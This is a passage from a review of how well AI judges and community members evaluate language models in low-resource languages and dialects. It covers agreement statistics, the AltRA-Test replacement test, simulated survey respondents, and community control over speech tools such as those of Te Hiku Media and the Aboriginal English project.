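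Nineteen people judged the 199 stories, each working only on those for their own community. Each identified with that community, had lived in its region and spoke its language. After an hour's introduction, they practised on 20 stories for a week and then met to discuss where they had disagreed. In the main study, they worked alone, marked the words and parts of pictures that felt right or wrong, and gave each story a score from 0 to 100. Each community then held three focus groups of about two hours each.

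Their objections show some of what a judge has to know. Sadza, a Zimbabwean food, turned up in stories for the Kikuyu, the Luo and the AmaXhosa. One AmaXhosa story presented *umxhentso*, a traditional dance, as food. Xichangana participants objected to a character who wore a hat to a medical appointment, which they considered disrespectful, and to Portuguese that sounded Brazilian. Other stories contained no mistakes but had so little local detail that they could have come from anywhere.

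Five AI judges (Kimi-K2.6, Gemma-4-31B, GPT-5.5 and two sizes of Qwen-3.5) scored the same stories and pictures on the same scale. They had a list of cultural details to look for, but no examples scored by community members. In the table, agreement is the intraclass correlation for a single human rater, where 1 is perfect.

| Community | People | Agreement among them | Their average score | Correlation with AI judges | AI average minus human average |
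|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luo | 6 | 0.63 | 65.6 | 0.82 to 0.89 | −6 to +6 |
| Hausa | 3 | 0.81 | 57.4 | 0.67 to 0.80 | +1 to +7 |
| Kikuyu | 4 | 0.60 | 76.2 | 0.50 to 0.64 | −16 to −2 |
| Xichangana | 4 | 0.33 | 24.5 | 0.39 to 0.51 | +36 to +45 |
| AmaXhosa | 2 | 0.63 | 62.8 | 0.26 to 0.40 | −1 to +15 |

For the Luo, the AI judges ranked the stories much as people did. For the AmaXhosa, no correlation stayed significant after Ochieng and colleagues corrected for testing 25 combinations of judge and community. The judges may still have matched AmaXhosa rankings to some degree, because with 40 stories a correlation had to reach about 0.47 to pass the corrected threshold. The highest AmaXhosa correlation was 0.40, and the true value could plausibly lie anywhere from 0.10 to 0.63. But the same judge reached 0.87 for the Luo.

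Having only two AmaXhosa raters doesn't explain the difference. Their averaged scores had a reliability of 0.77, so the highest correlation to expect with those scores is roughly the square root of that, or 0.88. Single raters also agreed equally well in both communities, at 0.63. Similarly, people agreed with each other about as much in Geordie as in West Frisian, but the accuracy of AI judges differed greatly between the two.

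The Xichangana result is the most worrying, because a constant error doesn't affect correlation. A judge that added 40 points to every human score would correlate perfectly with the human scores. Suppose a health charity published every story that scored at least 50. The AI judges' average scores for the Xichangana stories were in the 60s, so they would have passed a typical one. People gave the same stories an average of 24.5, with a standard deviation of only 4.5, so they would have rejected practically all of them.

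That small spread also explains most of the poor agreement in this community. The four raters agreed that the stories were bad but differed over how bad. A project that discarded communities with low agreement would have lost one of the clearest verdicts in the study. The AI judges' generous scores are harder to explain because these were the only stories in Portuguese, so the language may have mattered as much as the culture.

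### Judging Bashkir

Bashkir is a Turkic language and a state language of Bashkortostan, a republic in Russia. In *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models to a Low-Resource Agglutinative Language*, Arabov and Khaybullina (2026) compared AI judges with native speakers on model-generated Bashkir text. The rank correlations were between 0.33 and 0.46 for grammar and coherence, but only 0.16 for language correctness, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.11).

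The difference between the criteria is uncertain. A correlation of 0.16 with that p-value implies roughly 100 ratings, so the true figure could be as high as 0.35, and the true figure behind 0.33 could be as low as 0.14. None of these correlations is strong. Even at 0.46, the AI judges' ranking accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in the speakers' ranking. Arabov and Khaybullina conclude that evaluation still needs native speakers.

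### When several models agree

A project with no speakers might ask several models for labels and trust those they agree on. *NepPlural* (Nyachhyon, Khatiwada and Timilsina, 2026) tested this on YouTube comments about young people leaving Nepal to work abroad. The comments mixed English with Nepali in two scripts. Three native speakers labelled 300 of them for the writer's stance on migration, main motive, values and emotion, or marked them as expressing no view on migration.

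Three models (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6) then labelled the same comments in three ways. In the first, the researchers pasted 20 to 50 comments at a time into a chat window, and in the second, they sent the comments one by one. Both times, the models had to choose a label for every trait. In the third, the researchers again sent single comments but let the models answer that a comment expressed no view.

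The table gives agreement as Fleiss' kappa, a chance-corrected measure for three or more judges. The match with speakers is an F1 score averaged over the possible labels. For the last column, Nyachhyon and colleagues held out each speaker in turn and used only the labels the other two agreed on, to score people and models the same way.

| Who labelled, and how | Agreement among the three | Match with speakers' majority | Match where two speakers agreed |
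|---|---|---|---|
| Native speakers | 0.55 | – | 0.75 |
| Models, in batches | 0.17 | 0.32 to 0.39 | 0.34 to 0.40 |
| Models, one by one, label required | 0.72 | 0.47 to 0.49 | 0.49 to 0.51 |
| Models, one by one, "no view" allowed | 0.65 | 0.67 to 0.75 | 0.75 to 0.86 |

Choosing the method with the highest agreement between models would have meant choosing the wrong one. The models agreed most when they had to choose a label, but they then attributed opinions to all 116 commenters who, according to the native speakers, had expressed none. Allowing "no view" lowered agreement slightly but made the labels much better, which could only be discovered by comparing them with the speakers' labels.

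The best method brought the models up to the level of an individual native speaker. This is a good result for AI judges, but the last column leaves out the comments on which speakers differed most, and the three speakers belonged to the research team. Even with "no view" available, all three models classed a question about how much one can really save abroad as support for migration. On comments that expressed a view, the models also agreed with one another more than the speakers did (kappa of 0.59, compared with 0.42), so they may have settled on one reading where Nepalis hear several.

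Nepali also has about 32 million speakers. A method that works for Nepali may fail for a language that a model has hardly seen.

### Translation and riddles

Some evaluations have used AI judges successfully in much smaller languages. Burkert and colleagues had each model translate 100 English sentences into another language and then back into English. Three AI judges compared each result with the original and scored how much of the meaning had survived. On a sample of 300 such pairs, the judges' average scores had a correlation of 0.78 with the average scores of three professional linguists. The correlation was also 0.78 for the least-resourced languages in the sample, which included Tigrinya and Dzongkha.

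But the judges and the linguists compared English with English and saw no Dzongkha, and the linguists were native English speakers. The result shows that models can tell whether two English sentences mean the same thing. This is a clever way to measure translation without speakers, but it can miss mistakes they would notice. In Fijian, "to eat" is *kana* when the verb has no object and *kania* when someone eats something in particular. A model could wrongly write *kana* in a sentence about eating a fish, translate the sentence back into perfect English and get full marks.

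In a separate test of the language itself, professional linguists wrote sentences in each language, half with a grammatical error, and models had to identify which were which. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the best model scored 0.36 and most were near 0. They tended to accept bad sentences more than they rejected good ones. The test exaggerates the weakness because the linguists kept only sentences that had been misjudged by at least two of five models. Nearly all the models did no better than chance on the Japanese and Polish sentences as well as the Fijian ones, so the poor results weren't limited to small languages.

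Burkert and colleagues included only languages with a widely accepted standard and an institution that maintains it. This requirement ruled out Kurdish, which has competing standards and scripts, and would also rule out Cornish English. A good score on their test therefore wouldn't show that a model can judge a variety whose speakers disagree about what is correct.

The other encouraging case is *CulturalRiddles* (Nguyen, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 6,191 riddles that 167 native speakers wrote for 62 communities in 51 languages. The researchers tested 28 model configurations, which produced 170,520 responses. Native speakers labelled 68,067 different answers, covering 59% of the responses. Matching rules and two AI judges, which the researchers had validated against people, scored most of the rest.

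The AI judges here built on a great deal of human work. Grading an answer to a riddle is also much easier than solving the riddle, because the judge is given the author's answer. In one riddle from Luxembourg, the solver has to name "the black party", which is the Christian Social People's Party, or CSV. A judge with this answer only needs to know that the full name and the initials refer to the same party. Among the models that had to solve the riddles, the best got 79% right overall, but none got more than 22% right in the Lumasaba or Mongondow communities.

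### What separates the good results from the bad

AI judges did well on translations and riddles because people had already supplied something to check the replies against, either the English original or the riddle's answer. The AmaXhosa and Xichangana stories had no such reference, so judging them required knowledge from the AI itself of what people eat, how they speak and what they wear to a hospital. A community with few speakers may benefit more if those speakers write 200 questions with answers than if they grade 200 replies, because an AI judge can reuse the answers for each new model.

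This doesn't explain the Luo result, since those judges had no key either. Perhaps the Luo stories ranged from obviously wrong to convincing, which would make them easier to rank. The Xichangana stories were almost all bad, so there was little to rank, and even a good judge would have had a low correlation.

A language's number of speakers doesn't reliably predict whether an AI judge will work in it. Burkert and colleagues found that translation scores rose with a language's share of Common Crawl (a correlation of 0.86 on a logarithmic scale), but there were exceptions. Maltese has about half a million speakers and a tiny share of the web, yet it scored 0.74 out of 1, while Fijian scored 0.29. Burkert and colleagues suggest that Maltese benefits from carefully translated text because it is an official language of the European Union. Tagalog has about 80 million speakers, but they do much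 of their online writing in English, so models are trained on less Tagalog than its number of speakers would suggest. A project still has to test its judge against some speakers, because none of these findings can show whether a particular judge will work on a particular task.

### Testing whether a model can replace a person

*AltRA-Test* sets out a way to do this. The idea is that if a model judges as people do, putting its verdict in place of a person's shouldn't make the panel agree much less. The test works as follows:

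1. Collect at least three human labels for each of about 100 items, along with the model's label.
2. Draw items at random, allowing repeats, until the sample is as large as the original set.
3. Pick three human labels for each item drawn and calculate their agreement, Rh.
4. In each set of three, replace one label at random with the model's. Calculate agreement again, Rm.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 several hundred times.
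6. Pass the model if, in at least 95% of the repetitions, Rm + 0.1 × (1 − Rh) is greater than Rh.

Statisticians call this a non-inferiority test because the model can pass without being better than a person, as long as it isn't much worse. The term 0.1 × (1 − Rh) is the margin, which allows disagreement to grow by a tenth. If people agree at 0.60, their disagreement is 0.40 and may rise to 0.44, so when the model is on the panel, agreement has to stay above 0.56.

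The paper recommends using the test only when people agree at 0.2 or better, because a model that labels at random can pass when human agreement is very low. If the random model uses each label as often as people do, only one of the three pairs on each panel, the pair without the model, still agrees more than chance would predict, so agreement falls to about a third of what it was. When people agree at 0.20, the random model lowers agreement to 0.07 and fails, because the test requires more than 0.12. When people agree at only 0.05, the model lowers agreement to 0.02 but passes, because there was almost no agreement to lose and the test now accepts anything above −0.045. In the paper's simulations, random models began to pass once human agreement fell below 0.1.

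Across 20 datasets, models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset, or 95 when each model used its best prompt. On one dataset with known correct answers, eight of the nine set-ups that were at least as accurate as the average person passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did.

A small community could run this test, since three speakers who each label 100 items provide enough data. But the test resamples items, not people, so if the same three speakers label everything, a pass shows only that the model could replace one of them, not that it judges like the community.

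Agreement is also hard to measure when the labels are one-sided. The paper uses Krippendorff's alpha, which, like Cohen's kappa, can be near zero when judges approve almost everything. The Yorkshire panel might therefore miss the minimum alpha of 0.2 despite its AC1 of 0.96. A project may have to add some bad answers before it can learn anything about the judge.

### When the larger group decides who passes

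The simulations also covered a pool with two groups of judges, each with its own correct answers. The split ranged from nine against one to five against five. When one group dominated, a model that followed it could pass with somewhat more errors than a person. A model that followed the smaller group rarely passed, even when it made fewer errors than a person.

Suppose nine of ten judges call a reply polite and one calls it rude. Three judges picked at random will all say "polite" 70% of the time. Swapping one of their labels for an AI's breaks the agreement if the AI says "rude" and changes nothing if it says "polite". A model that judged Cornish English perfectly could therefore fail the test, and one that knew nothing about Cornish English could pass, if most of the judges spoke other kinds of English.

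The remedy is to run the test separately within each group, with at least three labels per item from that group. The paper did this with DICES-350, a collection of 350 chatbot conversations that 123 people had rated for safety. It divided the raters into 13 overlapping groups by age, education, gender and race. Four models passed when all raters were pooled, but only Gemma-3-12B passed in every group. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra failed only among Latinx raters, and GPT-5.6 Luna failed in three groups. All the failures were narrow, and taking 13 tests makes a model more likely to fail at least one by chance, so these results justify a closer look but don't prove bias.

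A model can also pass by being more uniform than people. If two judges say yes and one says no, replacing the dissenter with a model that says yes raises agreement, which the standard test does not penalize. *AltRA-Test* offers a stricter version in which a model fails if it raises agreement too much. This version suits projects meant to preserve disagreement, but it needs far more data. In simulations, a model as error-prone as the people passed only 36% of the time with 200 items and 52% with 300.

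### Using an AI judge alongside a few speakers

A project can use both an AI judge and its speakers. The AI judge scores every output, and speakers score a random sample. The project then compares the two sets of scores on that sample and adjusts all the AI scores accordingly. For the Xichangana stories, this would remove most of the 40-point inflation.

How much work this saves depends on the correlation, r. If the relation is roughly a straight line and the AI judge scores a very large number of outputs, n human-rated outputs give as precise an average as

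n / (1 − r²)

human-rated outputs would without the AI judge. Here is what 40 rated stories would be worth with the best AI judge for each community:

| Community | Highest correlation | 40 rated stories are worth |
|---|---|---|
| Luo | 0.89 | 192 |
| Hausa | 0.80 | 111 |
| Kikuyu | 0.64 | 68 |
| Xichangana | 0.51 | 54 |
| AmaXhosa | 0.40 | 48 |

The AI judge would do most of the rating for the Luo, but for the AmaXhosa it would leave raters with only eight fewer stories to rate. These figures slightly overstate how much a judge would help, because they use whichever judge happened to do best.

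They also count stories, not people, so the AmaXhosa result would still rest on the opinions of two women in their late twenties.

### Simulated members of a community

Some projects replace the people as well as their verdicts. They give a model the profile of someone such as a 60-year-old Luo shopkeeper who attends church, and ask it to answer as that person would. With enough profiles, the answers can look like survey results.

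A detailed profile doesn't supply knowledge that the model lacks. Ochieng and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to create 40 characters for each community, with 28 attributes ranging from religion to daily routine. Authors from those communities checked that the characters were plausible. The models that wrote stories about these characters still mistakenly included Zimbabwean food and Brazilian Portuguese.

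In the Nepali study, three other models answered questions about migration in the role of six invented people, each defined by a stance, a motive, a set of values and an emotion. Native speakers who didn't know the intended profile labelled the 108 answers. Each trait came through in 59% to 77% of the answers, but all four came through in only a third. The second figure is lower partly because an answer had to convey every trait to count. If the traits had succeeded or failed independently, all four would have come through in 24% of the answers, slightly less than the models achieved. Some of the misses may also be labelling errors, since speakers often disagreed about which view a real comment expressed.

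Even a perfect score would have shown only that a model can write in a role described to it. The researchers chose the six roles, so the answers could not show how many Nepalis hold the views those roles represent, or whether an important view was missing.

Asking more simulated people doesn't correct a model's error, because every answer comes from the same model. Suppose 60% of a community approves of something, but the model's estimate is 20%. A thousand simulated members will give a figure close to 20%, with a standard error of about one point, so the result will look precise but be off by about 40 points. Three randomly chosen real members would be a better source, since their figure would typically be off by about 28 points.

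If the model were off by only ten points, the simulation would be more accurate than the three votes. But a project can only find out how far off the model is by asking members of the community, and a check on one set of questions may not hold for another. Simulated members can still be useful before real members take part, such as for finding confusing questions in a survey. Their answers are guesses about the community, so a project that publishes them should report zero respondents.

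## What does evaluation run by the community look like?

Members of a community can do more than label a model's outputs. Suppose a hospital plans a phone line that transcribes callers' speech, and many of its callers speak a minority dialect. The hospital could pay some of them to mark transcripts as right or wrong according to the hospital's rules. It could ask them to write the rules themselves, including whether losing a polite form of address counts as a mistake. It could also let them decide whether the phone line opens.

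Most of the judges in earlier sections, such as the three speakers of Cornish English, only assigned labels. The people who judged stories for five African communities had a little more freedom, and the panels who chose a chatbot's dialect features helped write its rules. But in all of these studies, researchers decided what to build and test.

One kind of control doesn't guarantee the others. For example, a community organisation may have the power to block a system but only the developer's own test results to judge it by.

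### Speech recognition for Aboriginal English

Australia had more than 400 Indigenous languages before colonisation, and most are now extinct or critically endangered. About 80% of First Nations people there speak Australian Aboriginal English, which mixes English with features of those languages. A speaker might say "aks" for "ask", or call something good "dardy", a word from the Nyungar language of the south-west. Aboriginal English has no nationally agreed spelling, and other Australians often mistake it for bad English.

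In *Designing Speech Technologies for Australian Aboriginal English*, Hutchinson, Rodríguez Louro and colleagues (2025) ask whether speech technology can support speakers of Australian Aboriginal English, what could go wrong, and how researchers should involve the community. They think better speech recognition would help with dictation, captions, voicemail and automated phone lines. One risk is shame, because speakers of a stigmatised variety may blame themselves when a machine misunderstands them, whereas speakers of a mainstream variety tend to blame the machine.

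The paper's approach to involving the community is a project that Google and the University of Western Australia run together. Glenys Collard, a Nyungar researcher and native speaker of Aboriginal English, is one of the project's leaders and a co-author of the paper. Three Nyungar research assistants help collect the speech, and an Indigenous-owned firm designed the pictures that prompt people to talk. An Indigenous advisory committee meets every three months. The project covers Queensland, Alice Springs, and the south-west and Pilbara regions of Western Australia.

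Google paid for the project, chose its goal and will own any models it develops from the recordings. The university will own the recordings and oversee their use. In November 2023, the two signed a contract with a clause on Indigenous cultural and intellectual property, but the clause only commits them to work out together how far Australian protocols should apply. Hutchinson and colleagues acknowledge that the community did not drive the project. Aboriginal people have helped write many of the project's rules, but the paper mentions no power to stop Google from releasing a model.

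Consultation changed what the project does. Rodríguez Louro and Collard had previously recorded people through yarning, an Indigenous form of conversation and storytelling without set questions. Those recordings include stories of dispossession, trauma and suicide, and remain closed to outsiders. For recordings that Google would use, the researchers and the committee chose prompts on general topics instead. People record themselves at home, and Aboriginal assistants remove sensitive material before anyone else receives the data. This protects speakers. However, the recorded speech may be tidier than everyday talk, so a system could do better in testing than in use.

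The paper sets out a plan for evaluating the technology but reports no test results. The researchers plan to interview Aboriginal community members about how much exact transcription matters to them compared with other qualities. They will also adjust the usual error count to accept spellings that the community uses. Collard and her co-authors conclude that the technology is worth supporting if the process is participatory and culturally safe. The community has not yet evaluated a working system, so this is a judgement about the plan.

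The form of the questions will matter in those interviews because many Indigenous Australians find direct questions awkward or offensive. Some will answer "yes" to a non-Indigenous questioner even when they haven't fully understood, which linguists call gratuitous concurrence. A yes/no rubric like the Cornish one could therefore produce very high agreement mostly because the judges were being polite. Members know how people in their community say no, so letting them design the evaluation would help to avoid this.

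### What word error rate misses

The usual score for speech recognition is the word error rate:

(S + D + I) / N

Here S is the number of words the system replaced, D is the number it left out, I is the number it added, and N is the number of words in the correct transcript.

Suppose the correct transcript is "Blak artists on Gadigal Country" and the system writes "Black artists on Cadigal Country". Two of the five words differ, so the error rate is 40%. But Gadigal and Cadigal are both accepted spellings of the name of a people from the Sydney region, while "Blak" is a spelling that Indigenous people in Australia have deliberately adopted. Now suppose a patient says "She did not take her tablets this morning" and the system drops "not". The error rate is only 12.5%, one word in eight, but the mistake could be dangerous.

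A list of accepted spellings would reduce the first error rate to zero, but someone has to write the list, and a person who chose "Blak" on purpose may not accept "Black" as equally good. Counting wrong letters instead of wrong words doesn't solve the problem either, because "Cadigal" for "Gadigal" and "Kukatj" for "Kukatja" both count as one wrong letter in seven. Hutchinson and colleagues point out that Kukatj and Kukatja are unrelated languages whose homelands are thousands of kilometres apart.

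A transcript can also get the words right, or nearly right, and still lose the speaker's meaning or social stance, such as respect, familiarity or authority. To catch this, *Decolonizing Linguistic Policies in Automated Speech Recognition* (Cunningham, Mensah and colleagues, 2026) proposes pragmatic adequacy ratings, in which members of the community judge whether a system's output preserved both.

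In Hindi, for example, *aap* and *tum* both mean "you", but *aap* is more respectful. If every 20-word message to the hospital contains one *aap* and the system turns it into *tum*, the word error rate is only 5%, but every caller sounds too familiar. In Twi, a language of Ghana, a remark about someone's mother can be praise in context but look like an insult when translated literally.

The full audit has five steps:

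1. Describe where people will use the system, which varieties they speak and what could go wrong.
2. Build a test set that includes ordinary requests, specialist vocabulary, mixed languages, idioms, polite forms and requests that the system should refuse.
3. Choose the evaluators. Each variety needs fluent members of its community. Someone must calculate the error rates, and a high-stakes system also needs a local expert, such as a nurse for the hospital line.
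4. Record what kind of failure each one is, for example a wrong word, a changed meaning, lost politeness or a reason for distrust.
5. Let the community evaluators settle their disagreements and write down their reasons.

Cunningham and colleagues propose this framework but don't report a trial of it. The last step has a clear advantage over a majority vote, because a judge who is the only one to notice that a phrase is insulting can explain why and persuade the others. But a young judge may not want to contradict an elder. Keeping a record of everyone's ratings from before the discussion would show how often people gave way.

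The audit also counts people who stop using the system, because they usually don't fill in satisfaction surveys. Suppose 100 people call the hospital line, 60 hang up in frustration, and 36 of the remaining 40 say they are satisfied. Satisfaction is 90% in the survey but 36% among all callers. People who leave also stop sending corrections, so the system has less data in their dialect to learn from and may get worse for them.

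### Te Hiku Media and the right to set terms

Te Hiku Media is a Māori broadcaster in Kaitaia, in the far north of New Zealand. By 2017, according to The IBR's *Teaching the machines to speak*, it had digitised thousands of hours of songs, speeches and interviews with native speakers. Transcribing them by hand was slow and expensive, so Te Hiku worked with a local company, Dragonfly Data Science, to build Kaituhi, a tool that transcribes Māori automatically. Te Hiku also gathers speech from people who use Rongo, its pronunciation app.

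Te Hiku's article *He reo tuku iho, he reo ora* connects control of data with Māori self-determination and *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship. A guardian looks after something for others and doesn't own it outright. Te Hiku has turned this idea into the Kaitiakitanga Licence, which has separate versions for its different tools.

Under the Rongo version of the license, Te Hiku Media is the guardian of the recordings that users share. It may use them to improve its own pronunciation and speech recognition models, but only for purposes that fit Māori values and support the language. The Kaituhi version lets people use the tool, but not to create a competitor. Te Hiku Media treats any attempt to build Māori datasets or language models with Kaituhi as a violation. When other groups ask for help or access, Te Hiku Media gives priority to Indigenous communities and those who support them, according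 to *Data Sovereignty and the Kaitiakitanga License*.

Te Hiku Media argues that simply opening access to such tools and data, as many researchers would do for everyone's benefit, would let others colonise Māori digitally. The worry is reasonable, because a large company can do far more with free recordings than a small broadcaster can, and then sell the result back to the people who made the recordings.

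A Māori organisation decides what to build, who may use it and on what terms, which is much more control than the Aboriginal English partners have. But the licence is no evidence that a transcript is accurate, so Te Hiku's tools need testing as much as Google's do.

The licence also applies only to people who get their data or tools from Te Hiku. OpenAI's Whisper, a speech recognition model from 2022, learned from audio on the web that included Māori. Te Hiku's staff objected in a 2023 article, *OpenAI's Whisper is another case study in Colonisation*.

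The dispute has continued. In September 2026, Te Hiku's chief technology officer, Keoni Mahelona, was the guest on Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000's *Big Tech Colon-AI-lism* (2026), a podcast episode about the problems that arise when large companies bring their "solutions" to Indigenous languages. Two months later, the Māori technologist Amber Craig, speaking for herself and not for Te Hiku, argued that data should stay in Māori hands. *Māori tech expert pushes back against AI's grab for Indigenous knowledge* (Hill, 2026) quotes her as saying that technology companies "don't care about us".

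### Research networks, a government and a development bank

Speakers of many languages have no organisation like Te Hiku, but some can join a research network. *Beyond English-Centric AI* (Radiya-Dixit and Bogen, 2024) describes eight such networks. Masakhane, which works on African languages, lets members change roles, so someone who joins as a translator can learn to build models and later guide a project. Members can read the agendas and meeting notes, and they vote on what goes on the agendas.

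AmericasNLP organises shared tasks on Indigenous languages of the Americas, in which separate teams work on the same problem. The idea for one task, generating teaching materials automatically, came from researchers working with Mayan communities in Mexico. Choosing tasks this way gives a community some influence over the goal even if its members never write code.

The people who vote in Masakhane chose to join a network for language technology, so they probably favor such technology more than most speakers do. Voting is a good way to run the network, but it can't show whether Hausa speakers in general want a chatbot.

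OpenAI announced in 2023 that it was working with Iceland on an initiative that had begun with the country's president. Forty volunteers, led by Vilhjálmur Þorsteinsson of the language technology company Miðeind, ranked GPT-4's answers in Icelandic from best to worst. Iceland had advantages that few small communities share, including a settled written standard and a government that could get OpenAI's attention. Even so, OpenAI decided how to use the volunteers' rankings and when to release the model.

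Miðeind then published its own Icelandic tests and a leaderboard that compares models from different companies, a step that may be more useful to other communities. Icelanders can now test a new model by criteria written in Iceland, without waiting for its developer to invite them.

Speakers also helped the Inter-American Development Bank (IDB) test AI in Indigenous American languages. The IDB's *El desempeño de la inteligencia artificial en el uso de lenguas indígenas* credits interpreters, including Nahuatl interpreters, and language academies with a fundamental role in assessing the tools. But helping to assess a system doesn't mean agreeing that a company should offer it.

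| Project | What members of the community do | Who decides what to build or release |
|---|---|---|
| Cornish English study | Answer six set questions | The researchers |
| Iceland and OpenAI | Rank the model's answers | OpenAI |
| Aboriginal English project | Help to write prompts and transcription rules, and screen recordings | Google for the models, the university for the recordings |
| AmericasNLP | Help to suggest problems, through researchers | The organisers and teams |
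| Masakhane | Create data, build models and vote on agendas | Members, for the network's own work |
| Te Hiku Media | Build the tools and set the terms of use | Te Hiku |

### Refusal as a verdict

A community with real power to decide can decide that nobody should build the system. Most evaluations can't produce this result because they begin when a system already exists. AIthropology Lab's *A language is not an event* (2026) makes this criticism of a UNESCO discussion about AI and living heritage, held on 15 October 2026. The organisers asked how communities had taken part in designing applications, but gave less attention to whether anyone should have developed them.

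The title comes from an argument by Yásnaya Elena Aguilar Gil, an Ayuujk-speaking linguist from Ayutla Mixe in southern Mexico. She contrasts language with dance, which happens at a particular time and can be recorded. Language runs through arguments, silent thought and even dreams, and it survives because people use it at home, in school, in hospital and in court. She complains that governments encourage storytelling apps in Indigenous languages but not systems for health care or justice. She calls this "glottowashing", appearing to accommodate a language without doing so.

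She objects to AI mainly because of who owns it. In a column for *El País* in October 2026, she wrote that nobody would dispute including Indigenous languages if digital technologies were collective goods with free and fair access. As things are, she fears the languages will end up serving companies. She also asks whether AI is worth the water, energy and minerals it uses, and wants communities to answer that for themselves.

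Marco Martínez, another Ayuujk activist, argues that planning and adults passing a language on to children keep it alive. He rejects the idea that a language revives once a machine has learned it, and he sees no point in having the language in a system "if the code does not belong to us".

Other Indigenous people in Mexico see being left out as the greater danger. In September 2026, the Mixtec engineer Moisés Hilario López addressed the country's Congress in his own language. *They Want to Erase Us From the Digital Cloud* (Saldaña and Méndez, 2026) reports that he asked for living digital archives and for AI that learns from elders' voices.

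Ayuujk and Mixtec speakers can make different choices about their own languages. Disagreement among speakers of the same language is harder to handle. If a company trains a model on the language, the speakers who refused can't keep their language out of the model, but if an organisation blocks the model, the speakers who wanted it can't use it.

A community that refuses to let a model train on its recordings can change its mind next year, but it is very hard to remove recordings from a model already trained on them. This favours waiting when a community is undecided. The best objection to waiting is that some of the elders whose voices López wants to preserve will die in the meantime. The community could record them now in an archive it controls, and decide later whether any model may train on the recordings.

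Communities also need time and organisation to decide whether and how they want to engage with AI. In May 2026, the activist network Rising Voices brought together fifteen speakers of Tsotsil, Tseltal and Ch'ol in Chiapas to discuss this. These languages have more than a million speakers, so the meeting could only start the discussion. But in November, Update Me's *Desarrollan inteligencia artificial para comprender lenguas indígenas de México* (2026) reported that AI companies were already training a model that would include Indigenous languages of Mexico, and expected first results in about a year.

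A community can also refuse part of what a system does without banning it. Cunningham and colleagues use "productive non-recognition" to describe cases where people would prefer a system not to understand or record certain speech, perhaps because it is sacred or because they fear surveillance. A community could want the hospital line and still insist that it never store prayers. A system that respected this wish would score lower on an ordinary accuracy test.

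### What speakers want from a model

People who want language technology may not want the kind researchers like to build. Blaschke, Purschke and colleagues surveyed 327 speakers of German dialects and related regional languages for *What Do Dialect Speakers Want?* (2024). Respondents were most interested in tools that understand dialect, especially spoken dialect, such as voice assistants. They were less interested in tools that produce it, such as machine translation into dialect. Radiya-Dixit and Bogen suggest that a finding like this could lead to a shared task on speech tools.

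Communities also differ in what they want. Hutchinson and colleagues cite a survey of six creole-speaking communities, which found that some wanted language technology more than others. Speech tools were the most popular kind, which makes sense for languages that people seldom write.

At a forum in Mexico City in March 2025, 47 activists who between them speak more than 20 Indigenous languages discussed what they wanted from AI, without trying to agree on a single position. Global Voices' *Indigenous digital activists in Mexico assert their self-determination* (2025) reports that they hoped for search engines, voice agents and translation tools that didn't depend on large companies. Testing only a model's grammar would miss a problem that one participant, Verónica Aguilar, raised. She thought AI might be good for a language but bad for the values that came with it, because models learn from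 old, folkloric accounts that portray all Indigenous people as rural and good.

Whether a model should imitate a dialect is a separate question from whether it should understand one. Speakers of African-American English preferred chatbots that used mainstream English, and judges of several national varieties rejected many features that they knew people used. Smith and colleagues see risks either way. When people write to ChatGPT in one of eight less prestigious varieties of English, its replies contain at least 84% fewer features of that variety, which reinforces the idea that standard English is the proper way to write. But a model that imitates a dialect may produce a caricature, and a good imitation can help outsiders pose as members of a community. Russian misinformation accounts, for example, have pretended to be Black people online.

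Aboriginal people benefit from hearing others who talk as they do, but Hutchinson and colleagues worry that an assistant that "sounds Indigenous" could re-create a relationship in which an Indigenous person serves non-Indigenous customers.

The evidence favours a model that understands dialect but replies in the standard variety unless the user asks for something else. This default may not suit people who, unlike nearly all German dialect speakers, don't know the standard variety well. People may also have rejected dialect chatbots because the ones they tried were bad, so preferences could change if chatbots get better at imitating dialect.

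These wishes affect what a test should measure. If most people in Cornwall would rather get replies in standard English, a rubric that fails every answer not written in Cornish English would fail the answers they prefer.

### The cost to the people who take part

More control usually means more work, and the same few people tend to do it. Suppose a small language has ten speakers who are willing to judge AI outputs. If 15 projects a year each need three judges for 40 hours each, that comes to 1,800 hours, or 180 hours per person, which is more than a month of full-time work, not counting any time on advisory committees. Hutchinson and colleagues were wary of forcing control onto community partners, who are often short of money and already have too much to do.

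Paying people properly is the obvious remedy. AI4Bharat, a university lab that recorded speech in 22 Indian languages, paid participants according to daily wages in their district and let them skip tasks that made them uncomfortable. Developers can also share one set of questions and answers instead of each requesting a new set. An organisation that keeps some of the questions secret and runs the test itself can stop models from being trained on the answers.

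Privacy is a more awkward problem. Publishing each judge's labels is otherwise good practice because it preserves dissent, but it can reveal who the judges are. Suppose a project publishes the answers of three anonymous judges, and one of them, Anna, has told a neighbour that she was the only one who liked a certain reply. The neighbour can find that reply in the data, see which judge liked it and read all of Anna's other answers, including her views on arranged marriage.

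Including details about the judges makes them easier to identify. In a language with 1,000 speakers, if half are women, a tenth are in their twenties and a twentieth live in Zurich, there may be only two or three women in their twenties in Zurich. Publishing totals instead of individual answers helps, but a vote of three to nil still reveals each judge's answer to anyone who knows who was on the panel.

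A project can give judges more privacy on sensitive subjects. Few people mind others knowing how they spell a word, so individual labels on spelling are fairly safe to publish. For questions about values, the project could publish only totals from larger panels and let researchers apply to see individual labels. It could also give each judge a new code number for every batch of questions. That would make Anna harder to trace, but it would also make each judge's reliability harder to estimate.

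### Gatekeepers and comparisons

Whoever runs the evaluation gains power over other members. Te Hiku Media says it can change its Kaituhi licence as it sees fit. This helps it respond to companies, but it also means that a Māori developer who wants to use Kaituhi to build a new dataset depends on Te Hiku's judgement. Cunningham and colleagues warn that a few representatives can capture a participatory project, or that a company can use the community's involvement to make itself look good.

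Masakhane's open agendas and votes should make capture harder. Giving individuals the right to withdraw their own recordings would also help, since they could leave without an organisation's permission. An inexpensive extra check is to recruit a few judges by another route, perhaps through a clinic or a school, and compare their verdicts with those of the organisation's panel.

Some evidence suggests that involving people changes a project. The Aboriginal English team replaced open conversation with safer prompts. When AI4Bharat tested its role-play scenarios in a rural district, it changed "hailing a cab" to arranging transport for cattle or grain. These changes made the projects fit people's lives better, which is worth something in itself. But neither Hutchinson and colleagues nor Radiya-Dixit and Bogen compare their results with those of a similar project that gave the community less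 control, so we don't know how much community control improved the finished systems.

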